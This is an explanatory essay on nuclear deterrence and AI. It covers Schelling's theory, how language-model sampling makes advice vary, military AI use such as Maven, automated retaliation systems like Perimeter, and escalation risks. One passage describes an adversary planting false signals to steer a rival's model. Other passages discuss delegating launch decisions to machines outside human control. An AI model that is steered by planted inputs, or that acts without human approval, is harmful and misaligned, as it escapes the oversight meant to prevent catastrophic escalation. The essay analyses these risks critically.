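# Deterrence and the credibility of threats when AI agents shape an adversary's decisions

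## How deterrence works and where AI enters the decision

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade another state not to do something. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it with one another since the early Cold War. To be deterred, a state has to believe that it will be punished if it acts and won't be if it holds back. Armed forces now use AI systems to assess intelligence and propose options, and some of these systems are language models of the kind behind commercial chatbots. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an adversary weighing a threat may have to consider what an AI system will recommend as well as what a government wants.

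In a hypothetical crisis, Northland and Southland both have nuclear weapons. Midland, a small state on Southland's border, has none and is Northland's ally. Southland moves troops towards a Midland port, and Northland announces that if they cross the border, it will go to war, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

### Threats and assurances

Northland's announcement is a deterrent threat. If Southland had already taken the port, a threat of war unless it withdrew would be compellence, which means using a threat to make another state do something or stop what it is doing. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and wrote that compellence differs from deterrence in timing and initiative. A state that deters prepares its threat and waits for the other side to make the first move, while a state that compels usually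 has to start something itself, set a deadline, and stop once the other side complies. It must also say how much compliance is enough, since a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far. Compellence therefore requires the threatening state to make more separate decisions, and advice from a machine could matter in each of them.

Credibility is the target's belief that the threat will be carried out if its condition is met. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, breaks this into two perceptions, that the threatening state has the capability and that it has the will. Southland can count Northland's missiles, but it cannot observe Northland's resolve, which is its willingness to accept losses and risks rather than give way. It has to infer resolve from signals, the statements and acts that reveal a state's intentions. A speech is a weak signal because it is easy to make. Stationing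 Northland's own soldiers in the Midland port is a stronger one, because a government that did not mean to fight would hesitate to put them there. Even a strong signal is not enough by itself. The political scientist Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, stresses that a threat's effect depends on how the adversary perceives and understands it.

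The other half of deterrence is assurance, the target's belief that it will be spared if it complies. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, insists that the threatened pain must appear to depend on the victim's behaviour, because a person who expects to die whatever he does has no choice to make. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars of international relations have concentrated on threats and neglected assurance. Suppose Southland's leaders put the chance of war at 40 percent if they invade and 5 percent if they do not, which gives them a reason to stay out. If they come to think the chance is 40 percent either way, they still believe the threat as much as before, but it no longer gives them a reason to stay out.

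A threat may even give an enemy a reason to attack. Schelling points out that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has a stronger incentive to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. Crisis stability means that neither side sees an advantage in striking first during a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) uses the wider term strategic stability for a balance in which war would start only if somebody deliberately chose it. He ties that balance to second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A state that is sure of its second strike has more time to check an alarming report than one that fears losing its missiles on the ground.

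### Why the threat is hard to believe

Suppose that Southland's troops cross the border despite Northland's threat. Northland's leaders must now decide whether to carry it out. Fighting could destroy their own cities, while backing down means losing Midland and some reputation. They had good reason to threaten war before the invasion, because they would lose little if the threat worked. Now that it has failed, most of the reasons to fight a nuclear war are gone. Southland's leaders can work through this reasoning in advance, and they may conclude that Northland will back down.

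Schelling thought Soviet leaders in the Cold War would expect the Americans to reconsider at the last moment and find a way to offer "one more chance". Retaliation after an attack also protects nobody. Schelling observes that a hundred million deaths would be useless in stopping a Soviet attack, especially if they came afterwards. A threat of nuclear war can still deter, although the war would also damage the state that starts it. Similarly, a truck driver who believes a pedestrian crossing against the lights will keep walking will stop, even though the pedestrian would be hurt far more in a collision.

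A threat is most credible when a state is defending its own territory. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. He treated the national border as a rough line between threats that are credible without being stated and threats that a government has to work to make credible. Extended deterrence, which means protecting an ally by threatening war on its behalf, relies on the second kind. Northland hardly needs to announce that it would retaliate if Southland bombed its capital. But if Southland takes a port in Midland, Northland's cities are still intact, and retaliating would put them at risk for another country's harbour. For the same reason, Defense Priorities describes the American "nuclear umbrella" over allies as a strain on credibility. Midland's government, like Southland's, will be asking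 whether Northland would really retaliate, and it may look for protection elsewhere if it doubts that Northland would.

Strategists have proposed two main ways to make a threat credible. One is tying hands, which means making it damaging or impossible to back down later. The other is brinkmanship, which means pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Both are relevant to a machine whose output its owner cannot fully predict.

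### Why one question can get two answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and begins again. Engineers call the draw sampling. A setting named temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is

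p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes nearly all the probability. Dividing by a large *T* shrinks the gaps and gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

Suppose Northland's staff ask a model what to do about the troops near the port and, for simplicity, that there are only three possible answers, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

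| Answer | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Mobilise | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Strike | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The model and the question are the same in all three columns. At temperature 1 the most likely answer is "wait", but a staff that asked the question ten separate times would have about a 61 percent chance of getting "strike" at least once. At temperature 0.5 the chance is about 15 percent. A small probability per question can add up over a long crisis, when officers consult a system repeatedly.

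Actual recommendations run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each sampled token affects those that follow. A report that happens to begin by calling the troop movement an exercise will tend to keep treating it as one. Often the variation is harmless because two runs give the same advice in different words. Deterrence depends more on how much the advice itself varies, which can't be determined from the table for any real model.

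Setting the temperature to zero makes the model pick the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the output can still vary. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits, and a server that handles many requests together may not always add in the same order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the text. A system that searches live intelligence files may also find different documents an hour later, which changes the model's input. Repeatable answers can also be wrong, since a model at zero temperature can recommend the same mistake every time.

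A stochastic agent is an AI system that draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different decisions. In arguments about such agents and deterrence, people often conflate three properties that have different consequences.

Inconsistency means that the answer varies between runs on the same input, as when Northland's staff submit one file twice and get "wait" and then "mobilise". Sensitivity means that the answer changes with wording or order even though the substance is the same. For example, the advice might change because the file says that Southland is "massing" troops rather than "assembling" them, or because it lists the strike option first. Manipulability means that an adversary can change the answer on purpose. Southland might plant radio traffic about an exercise because it expects Northland's system to treat the traffic as a sign of peaceful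 intent.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. At zero temperature, it may answer the same prompt almost identically every time and still change its answer when a single adjective changes. An adversary can manipulate a model that is sensitive to wording only if it can get material into the model's input and predict how that material will shift the output. In the port crisis, an inconsistent model exposes Southland to a risk it cannot control, whereas a manipulable one gives Southland a way to influence the advice. Human advisers are also inconsistent, suggestible and open to deception, so the useful comparison is between a staff with the model and one without it.

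Northland may not understand its own system much better than Southland does. Lonergan notes that even the engineers who build generative models struggle to reconstruct how a model arrived at a particular output, and that companies keep their models and training data proprietary. A government can therefore make a threat in good faith without knowing what its own software will recommend when it must decide whether to carry out the threat.

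### Three places in the decision

How much any of this matters depends on where the AI system is used. Nuclear command and control is the set of arrangements for warning, ordering and restraining nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions into which US doctrine divides it: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management is largely training, maintenance and supply. The other four correspond to three places where an AI system could affect a threat.

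Warning and assessment covers situation monitoring. Satellites detect launch vehicles leaving a Southland base, and software classifies the movement as an exercise or as preparation for war. Everyone later in the decision process works from that classification. Such software has a particular weakness in the nuclear case because its developers have no large record of real nuclear attacks to train it on. Horowitz points out that they would have to use simulated data, which raises the risk of an unnoticed flaw. An adversary or a third party might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

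Advice on options covers planning and consultation before a decision. Here the system provides decision support. It might draft several responses to the crossing of the border, predict Southland's reaction to each and rank them, but a person makes the choice. Southland then has to estimate what the system will recommend and how much the people reading the recommendation will defer to it.

Execution means directing forces to carry out a decision. If Northland had delegated its response to an AI, an action sampled from the AI's probability distribution would become an act of war without anyone having chosen it at the time. To predict that response, Southland would have to estimate only how the AI would behave.

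How much AI influences the decision at each point depends on how much time leaders have. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, notes that they may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios and only minutes in others, such as a launch on warning of an incoming attack. Northland's staff can rerun a question, reword it and argue about the result if they have days, but they may see only the first answer if they have minutes.

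AI output from one of the three places can also reach the others. Shanahan says the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many more systems outside the nuclear enterprise feed into it or could. He worries most that a language model used in ordinary intelligence work will influence an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners with no label to show that a machine helped write it.

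### What armed forces are known to use

The best-documented case is Project Maven, an American program. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Pentagon began the project in 2017 to bring AI to military users, and the data company Palantir became its main industrial partner after Google withdrew in 2018. Its product, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources and supports targeting decisions. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which the system turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available weapons and presented a commander with options. The system therefore contributes to both assessment and advice. Users could question it in ordinary language through Anthropic's Claude model, but by April 2026 that arrangement was ending in a dispute over the company's limits on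 military use.

US forces have used these tools in war. During the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to statements by senior officials reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. Of these uses, simulation is the most relevant to deterrence because it involves predicting how an opponent will respond. The public accounts do not establish how much the simulations influenced any commander's decision.

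Maven has since become harder to remove. Defense One (2026) reported in March that it would soon be a program of record, a status that gives it more durable funding. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

NATO has its own version, which reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network (NATO, 2026). The platform can work with different models, including those from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it automated some of the scripting and some of the opposing force's responses, so officers practised against an enemy whose moves came partly from software. About 550 people used it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre,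 according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

Evidence about nuclear forces is much thinner. US early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects advances in AI to affect how these systems process, verify and present information as the United States modernises them. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, and several have pledged to keep humans in control. He considers indirect use, through neighbouring systems, all but certain. He also quotes the then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Whether this plan for decision support counts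 as direct integration depends on where one draws the boundary of the nuclear system.

These accounts leave out most of what an analyst of deterrence would want to know, including the temperature at which military models run, how often their advice changes when staff repeat a question, and whether anything Maven produces reaches nuclear planners. They are also almost entirely about the United States and its allies, and much less is public about China, Russia and the other nuclear-armed states. With a record like this one, Southland's analysts could be fairly sure that Northland's staff consult a model, but they would be guessing at what it tends to recommend.

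## The case that automation and chance make threats more believable

Once Southland's troops hold the Midland port, Northland's leaders have little to gain from the war they threatened, and Southland's leaders can see that. One answer is for Northland to arrange beforehand that its leaders can't reconsider. If a machine would carry out the threat, or if the crisis could get out of everyone's control, Southland can believe the threat without believing that anyone would choose a nuclear war. The argument that automating nuclear launch would make threats more believable is serious, though very few scholars want a state to do it, and its main parts are older than modern AI.

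### Giving up the choice

Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a person who threatens something he would rather not do has a reason to bind himself to it, because he never has to carry out a threat that works. He took the term "last clear chance" from accident law, where it refers to the last point at which somebody could have prevented a collision. A commitment leaves that chance with the other side. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other realises it, the other has to yield.

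Strategists usually present this as the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists Northland's first.

| | Southland swerves | Southland drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Northland swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Northland drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each state does best by doing the opposite of what it expects the other to do. Northland can therefore win by giving up its option to swerve. If it throws its steering wheel out of the window, the top row of the table no longer applies. Southland must then choose between −1 for swerving and −100 for driving on, so it swerves.

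Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it, and it is fatal if both drivers do it. Schelling imagined two bargainers who each mail a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, which commits both to incompatible positions.

Schelling also saw that people can commit themselves by handing a decision to someone else. The agent may have instructions that the opponent can see are hard to change, or it may have different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. In some of Schelling's examples, a device takes the place of the agent. Trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock, and banks fitted time locks to their vaults so that a robber would gain nothing by threatening a clerk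 who couldn't open the vault before nine o'clock.

### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Northland may not want to bind itself to certain war over a harbour. Schelling's alternative was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Pauly and McDermott retell his analogy of two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*. Neither climber can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel. Whichever climber cares less about winning will give in first. The purest real example Schelling could think of was a fighter jet buzzing another aircraft, where both pilots worry about a collision even if neither intends one.

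In a passage that Pauly and McDermott quote, Schelling held that the risk must come from outside the threatener's control. The sources he suggested included accidents, third parties, "imperfection in the machinery of decision" and "processes that we do not entirely understand". The last phrase describes language models well, though he wrote it long before they existed. If Southland's leaders suspect that Northland's system might set off a strike for reasons nobody can reconstruct, they have reason to be cautious even if they are sure Northland's president doesn't want a war.

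Chance also lets a state make a smaller threat than its weapons would otherwise allow. In Schelling's example, a man who has a grenade but wishes he had tear gas can threaten a percentage chance of setting off the grenade. This is useful because threats sometimes fail, whether because the opponent has unusual preferences or because the message doesn't get through. A man who has committed himself to a 20 percent chance of an explosion will then survive four times in five. A threat can also go off before the opponent can comply, just as a dog kept to bite trespassers may bite a visitor. If that danger grows with the probability of carrying out the threat, the best threat is the smallest one that still deters.

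In principle, a device could supply the element of chance. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, recalls Schelling's "little black box", which would start a war automatically "if the right (or wrong) combination comes up on any given day" and would keep running until the adversary complied. With a 1 percent chance each day, the total risk of war would reach 26 percent after thirty days. A more automatic box gives an enemy less reason to hold out to test its owner's resolve. Johnson adds that when the risk comes from outside the two governments, backing down may do less damage to a government's reputation, because the crisis is less of a contest of wills between them.

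### From tied hands to the doomsday machine

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show resolve. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes the first, sinking costs, as paying in advance, for instance by deploying forces overseas, and the second, tying hands, as staking the leaders' political credibility on a response to aggression. Northland sinks costs if it builds a base in Midland, since it has spent the money whether or not Southland invades. It ties its hands if its president promises on television to fight. The promise costs nothing to make, but she will lose political credibility at home if she backs down.

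A president in that position can still back down and accept the disgrace. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that other well-known ways of making nuclear threats credible have the same weakness. A government can put its forces on hair-trigger alert or give junior officers the authority to launch, but unless something malfunctions, a human still has to decide to fire. Delegating the launch to a computer removes that decision. They quote Reiter, who calls this perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands, since "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Sacks describes a milder, non-nuclear version, in which a navy openly switches an unmanned blockade to autonomous mode so that an approaching enemy knows no officer will decide whether to shoot.

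The extreme case is the doomsday machine, a device that would destroy everybody, including its owner, if an enemy did something forbidden. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made this thought experiment famous around 1960. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character calls such a machine "completely credible, and convincing" because no human can meddle with it.

A doomsday machine deters only if the enemy knows about it. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet government has switched its machine on but hasn't yet announced it, so the machine deters nobody. The machine must also go off only when the enemy commits the forbidden act, since otherwise the enemy has no assurance that holding back will prevent it from going off. And it must be hard for its owner to switch off. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment. An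 enemy who knows there is an off switch can therefore act first and count on the owner to use it.

The harder an automated retaliation system is to stop, the more believable the threat, but also the worse the consequences if its sensors falsely detect an attack, as early-warning systems did several times during the Cold War.

### Perimeter and the proposal for an American version

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its system was called Perimeter, and is better known in the West as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it reportedly worked:

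1. Somebody activated the system. Until then it could do nothing.
2. It monitored a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected one, it checked whether there was still a working communications link to the Soviet leadership. A working link meant that the leaders could decide for themselves.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were dead too, and transferred the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
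5. The officer decided whether to launch.

Perimeter, which may still be active in some form, thus automated the transfer of authority but left the launch to an officer, who could have refused. It therefore supports the case less than its nickname suggests. The system also became public knowledge only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and a government that wanted to convince an enemy it was bound to retaliate would have advertised it.

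Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own automated "dead hand". Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, trace the proposal to a fear of decapitation, meaning an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can respond. Supporters of automation point to hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones, which shorten the time available to detect an attack, decide how to respond and transmit orders. An enemy with such weapons might hope to wreck the American command system before anyone could use it. If the response were automatic, destroying the leadership would no longer prevent retaliation, and the enemy would have less reason to try.

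This argument is about whether a state *could* retaliate after losing its leaders, whereas Southland doubts that Northland is willing to fight for Midland. A dead hand that responds to nuclear explosions on Northland's soil would not protect Midland. To protect its ally this way, Northland would have to set the machine to retaliate if Southland crosses Midland's border, a trigger that makes mistakes more likely and involves much lower stakes.

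Schwartz and Horowitz examine a scenario in which an aggressor, Russia, invades Estonia and announces that its computers will launch a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Their survey experiments in Britain found some evidence, not all of it consistent, that automation made the threat more credible or more effective.

Their respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real adversary would have to work that out. People still have to design an automated launch system, activate it and, if it has an override, refrain from using it. Leaders are usually reluctant to give up control over launch decisions, so Southland might not believe an announcement that Northland's leaders had done so. Northland couldn't easily prove it, because, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, a state won't share its source code for fear that the enemy will find a weakness in it. A state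 also has an incentive to bluff, since a system that doesn't exist can still deter an enemy who believes it does.

As partial remedies, they suggest that a state could demonstrate the system or stake its reputation on a public statement, and that the adversary's spies might confirm the claim. They also argue that a reasonable chance that the machine is on may be frightening enough. That is plausible when the punishment is nuclear war. But the same reasoning applies to a threat made without automation, because Southland already had to allow for some chance that Northland's president meant what she said. Automation helps only if it makes Southland think the threat is more likely to be carried out.

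### A fixed rule and a sampled model

The doomsday machine and Perimeter both follow a rule, which Schelling thought was essential. For maximum credibility, he wrote, a threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion", because both sides will be looking for a way out when it is time to act. He advised attaching threats to visible deeds instead of intentions, even if the choice of deed is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a threat might penalise carrying a weapon instead of using one. Perimeter's reported conditions were of this type, and its designers could have stated them briefly and disclosed them to Washington.

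A language model that reads intelligence reports and decides whether Southland has attacked Midland has no fixed trigger. Northland can publish the model's instructions, but not a list of the reports that would lead to a strike, because it doesn't know which ones would. If armed men without uniforms seize a customs post at night, the model might classify it as an invasion on one run and a robbery on the next. Southland's leaders could therefore hope to get away with a series of small steps, much as they could against a hesitant human government. Northland gives up control of the decision when it delegates to a sampled model, as it would with a fixed rule, but neither side can be sure what would lead to a strike.

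The passenger might still frighten the other driver, so a sampled model could be better suited to brinkmanship than to tying hands. Schelling's black box was also random, but its owner sets the odds in advance and can announce them, and the box stops when the adversary complies. With a sampled model, nobody can look up the chance that it will order a strike based on next week's intelligence, and nothing in the sampling procedure guarantees that the chance falls to zero if Southland withdraws.

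Sacks sorts these possibilities in a scenario where an enemy fleet approaches a naval blockade that a state has set up with autonomous weapons. He asks whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has conveyed that they do.

| | The defender has conveyed that the weapons are predictable | The defender has not |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are predictable | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
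| Weapons are unpredictable | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks accepts that unpredictability alone can deter, since an attacker may hold back for fear of what an unfamiliar weapon will do. But he considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of the four, because both sides know where the line is and what will happen if someone crosses it. A tripwire bluff lasts only until the enemy learns how the weapons perform, so he recommends that states test autonomous weapons openly, even though this reveals some secrets. States that followed his advice would be trying to make their machines behave less like a sampled model and more like a fixed rule.

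These arguments concern machines that carry out a decision. A model that only gives advice doesn't commit Northland's president to anything, since she can ignore it or tell her staff to run the question again. It can make her more likely to make a mistake, and in that sense it may leave something to chance, but she still decides whether to carry out the threat.

### Leaders who try to seem unpredictable

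Leaders have also tried to benefit from unpredictability without a machine. Schelling argued that it doesn't always help a government to look rational and in control of itself, an idea known as the rationality of irrationality. President Richard Nixon had his own version, the madman theory. He wanted North Vietnam's leaders to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. Pauly and McDermott recount that he instructed Henry Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was "out of control". In October 1969 he ordered an alert in which eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace, turned at the last minute and circled nearby.

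It didn't work. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, later explained that Nixon was withdrawing American troops step by step, so his stick was getting "smaller and smaller". The Soviet ambassador took the performance as a sign that Nixon was not a strong leader. Pauly and McDermott conclude that the North Vietnamese thought Nixon was calculating and only pretending to be reckless, and that his attempt to manipulate them hardened their opposition.

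A more convincing madman might have failed for another reason. Pauly and McDermott offer an explanation based on assurance, citing the political scientist Roseanne McManus's work on how perceived madness affects coercion. A leader who really is unpredictable may punish his adversary whatever it does, so the adversary has no clear reason to comply. Nixon's failure is only one case, and it can't show that a reputation for madness never helps. But the two explanations together put a would-be madman in a difficult position, because an act convincing enough to make opponents believe his threat also makes them doubt that he would stop if they complied.

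A sampled model avoids the first problem because its unpredictability is real, but the second remains because Southland still has to believe both that the model might order a strike if the troops stay in the port and that it won't if they leave.

### Leaders still have to choose

Pauly and McDermott object to the theory of brinkmanship on more basic grounds. They argue that chance events don't take the decision away from leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems gave several false reports of missiles. None of this led to nuclear war, because after each event somebody still had to decide how to respond. In their version of the cliff analogy, a climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and then chooses whether to climb back up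 or go further down.

Pauly and McDermott argue that much of the danger in a nuclear crisis comes from the people making the decisions. Leaders who are angry, humiliated or set on revenge may retaliate even when it does their country no good. An adversary who understands this has some reason to believe a threat that a calculating leader would never carry out. If Pauly and McDermott are right, Northland may not need a machine to make its threats believable. Replacing a furious president with a computer could even remove some of what Southland feared, unless Northland's engineers had programmed the computer to retaliate regardless.

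Their objection explicitly excludes a doomsday machine that already exists, so it does not undermine the case for full automation. It mainly weakens the claim that partial automation, or an erratic adviser, would have the same effect.

Leaders may not accept full automation. Pauly and McDermott report that some scholars think threats that leave something to chance are rare in practice, because leaders in a crisis try to keep control. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser even write of "the brinkmanship myth". A government that tries to keep control is unlikely to hand its nuclear weapons to a computer, and its adversaries will doubt any announcement that it has. Schwartz and Horowitz think such an announcement would be easier to believe from a government that was losing a war, or from an autocracy known to distrust its own military.

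## The case that unpredictable agents weaken deterrence

AI can affect Northland's threats even if it doesn't control the country's missiles. Suppose Northland's officers use models only to track Southland's troops, judge what they are doing and draft orders. Pessimists argue that even this weakens deterrence, because it makes military movements harder to interpret, leaves leaders less time to bargain, adds new sources of false alarm and makes each side fear for its own weapons. Southland may well become more frightened, but that won't keep its troops at home unless it also believes it won't be attacked if it holds back.

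### Movements that may be mistakes

Suppose Northland sends its mobile missile launchers out of their garrison while Southland's troops gather near the port. Southland's analysts would normally infer that Northland's president ordered the move despite the risk of provoking a war, and that she is therefore more likely to fight for Midland than they had thought. But if they know that Northland's staff rely on a model, the move could also mean that the model mistook an exercise for an invasion and a busy officer approved its recommendation to disperse the launchers. The move is then weaker evidence of the president's resolve, and Southland may dismiss a warning that she intended.

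Such ambiguity may be dangerous for reasons the political scientist Robert Jervis gave in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people fit new information to what they already believe, and that governments tend to see an adversary's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. If Southland's leaders already think Northland is bluffing, the possibility of a software error lets them keep thinking so. If they think Northland is preparing to attack, they may mistake a real software error for part of the plan.

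Northland would struggle to correct that impression. Southland can't observe how much autonomy a weapon has, and Horowitz notes that it is hard to show that an incident involving software was an accident. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) describes a case in which a fault causes one state's autonomous system to damage another's nuclear launcher. In a crisis, the victim could mistake this for the start of a larger attack.

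Gestures of restraint also become harder to trust. In June 2025 Iran answered American air strikes on its nuclear sites by firing missiles at a US base in Qatar. Nobody was hurt, and President Trump publicly thanked Iran for giving notice beforehand. His reaction made sense if Iran's leaders had deliberately chosen a harmless attack. If software had picked the target and the timing, the Americans would have had more reason to think they had been lucky.

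Allies may be the most sensitive to this kind of doubt. The RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) cites British defence minister Denis Healey's estimate that 5 percent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. Doubts that hardly change Southland's plans might therefore persuade Midland to look for another protector.

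Signals between human governments have never been clear either. When Soviet forces shot down the U-2 over Cuba, Washington had to respond without knowing that Moscow hadn't authorised it. A government that wants to be understood can choose a signal that a model is unlikely to have produced by mistake, such as a televised promise or a telephone call from the president. If a general has to approve the dispersal of the launchers, his approval reveals something about Northland's resolve, whether an officer or a model suggested the move. The pessimists' argument is therefore most convincing where a system acts without approval, or where officers approve whatever it proposes.

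### Different ideas of deterrence

Two states can also misread each other because they mean different things by deterrence. Zatsepina (2025), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West differ in this way, and that AI systems built on one concept of deterrence may misinterpret a state acting on the other. The Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". A state that deters in Schelling's sense prepares its threat and waits. The Russian concept includes acting first to restrain an opponent, in peace and war, and it combines nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, diplomacy and information operations. Russia's official policy of 2024 also calls for keeping the adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

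Suppose Southland follows the Russian approach, while Northland's model has learned mostly from Western writing. Southland jams Midland's radars to discourage Northland from sending troops. Northland's model classifies the jamming as the start of an attack, because in most of its training data a state that only wants to deter doesn't move first. Northland raises its alert level, and Southland's system recommends firmer measures to restrain Northland. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately without realising that the other will see the act as an escalation. It can happen even if both systems work as their designers intended.

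Human analysts already misread how adversaries reason. Zatsepina cites work by Kofman and Fink on a supposed "yield gap". Western analysts had assumed that Russia was counting on its low-yield nuclear weapons to put Washington in a dilemma over how to respond. Kofman and Fink found no such reasoning in Russian military doctrine, and thought Russian strategists were relying on the United States having less at stake in a distant regional war. A model trained on the Western analysts' reports could repeat their mistake, and its users might never learn where the error came from.

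But people made that error without AI, and a model might help to correct it. Northland could ask one to argue from Southland's doctrine. Zatsepina reports Holmes and Wheeler's proposal to use AI to help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, but she thinks such benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. Those conditions seem too demanding here, since Northland could use a model to question its own assumptions without Southland's cooperation. She doesn't test any system, so it remains open whether models misread foreign doctrine more often than staff officers do.

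### Less time to bargain

Bargaining in a crisis takes time. Each government has to notice what the other has done, decide whether it is enough and make an offer in return. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had thirteen days, which they used to exchange letters and look for terms both could accept.

Horowitz explains how AI could shorten this process even if no state automates its nuclear weapons. Armed forces want AI partly so that they can fight at "machine speed", finding targets and assigning weapons before an opponent can react. Fighting this fast can win a war sooner, but he warned in a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business* that it can also lose one sooner. A government that expects a very fast defeat may fear that it won't have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, so it might plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, or authorise lower-ranking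 officers in advance to launch. Both plans remove chances for its leaders to stop. Hurried leaders are also more likely to rely on intuition instead of careful reasoning.

GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on autonomous weapons, distinguishes greater speed from reduced human control. The two tend to go together in practice because a person who has to approve every shot slows the system down.

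In the port crisis, Southland might halt its troops at the border to see whether Northland will negotiate. If Northland's system has already proposed strikes on the troops' supply lines, and officers have approved them within minutes, the strikes will land after the troops have stopped. Southland's leaders would learn that complying didn't protect them. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that commanders under pressure may receive a ready-made list of responses that omits more creative solutions. They might never see an unusual compromise that could end the crisis.

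The usual analogy is the "flash crash" on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the US regulators who investigated it, a large investor started an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the original program sell faster. Although nobody had intended a crash, the main share indexes fell by a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

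The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that when opposing AI systems respond to each other in ways people can't predict or control, human oversight may only delay escalation unless there is some way to stop the systems on every side. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, also argue that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable.

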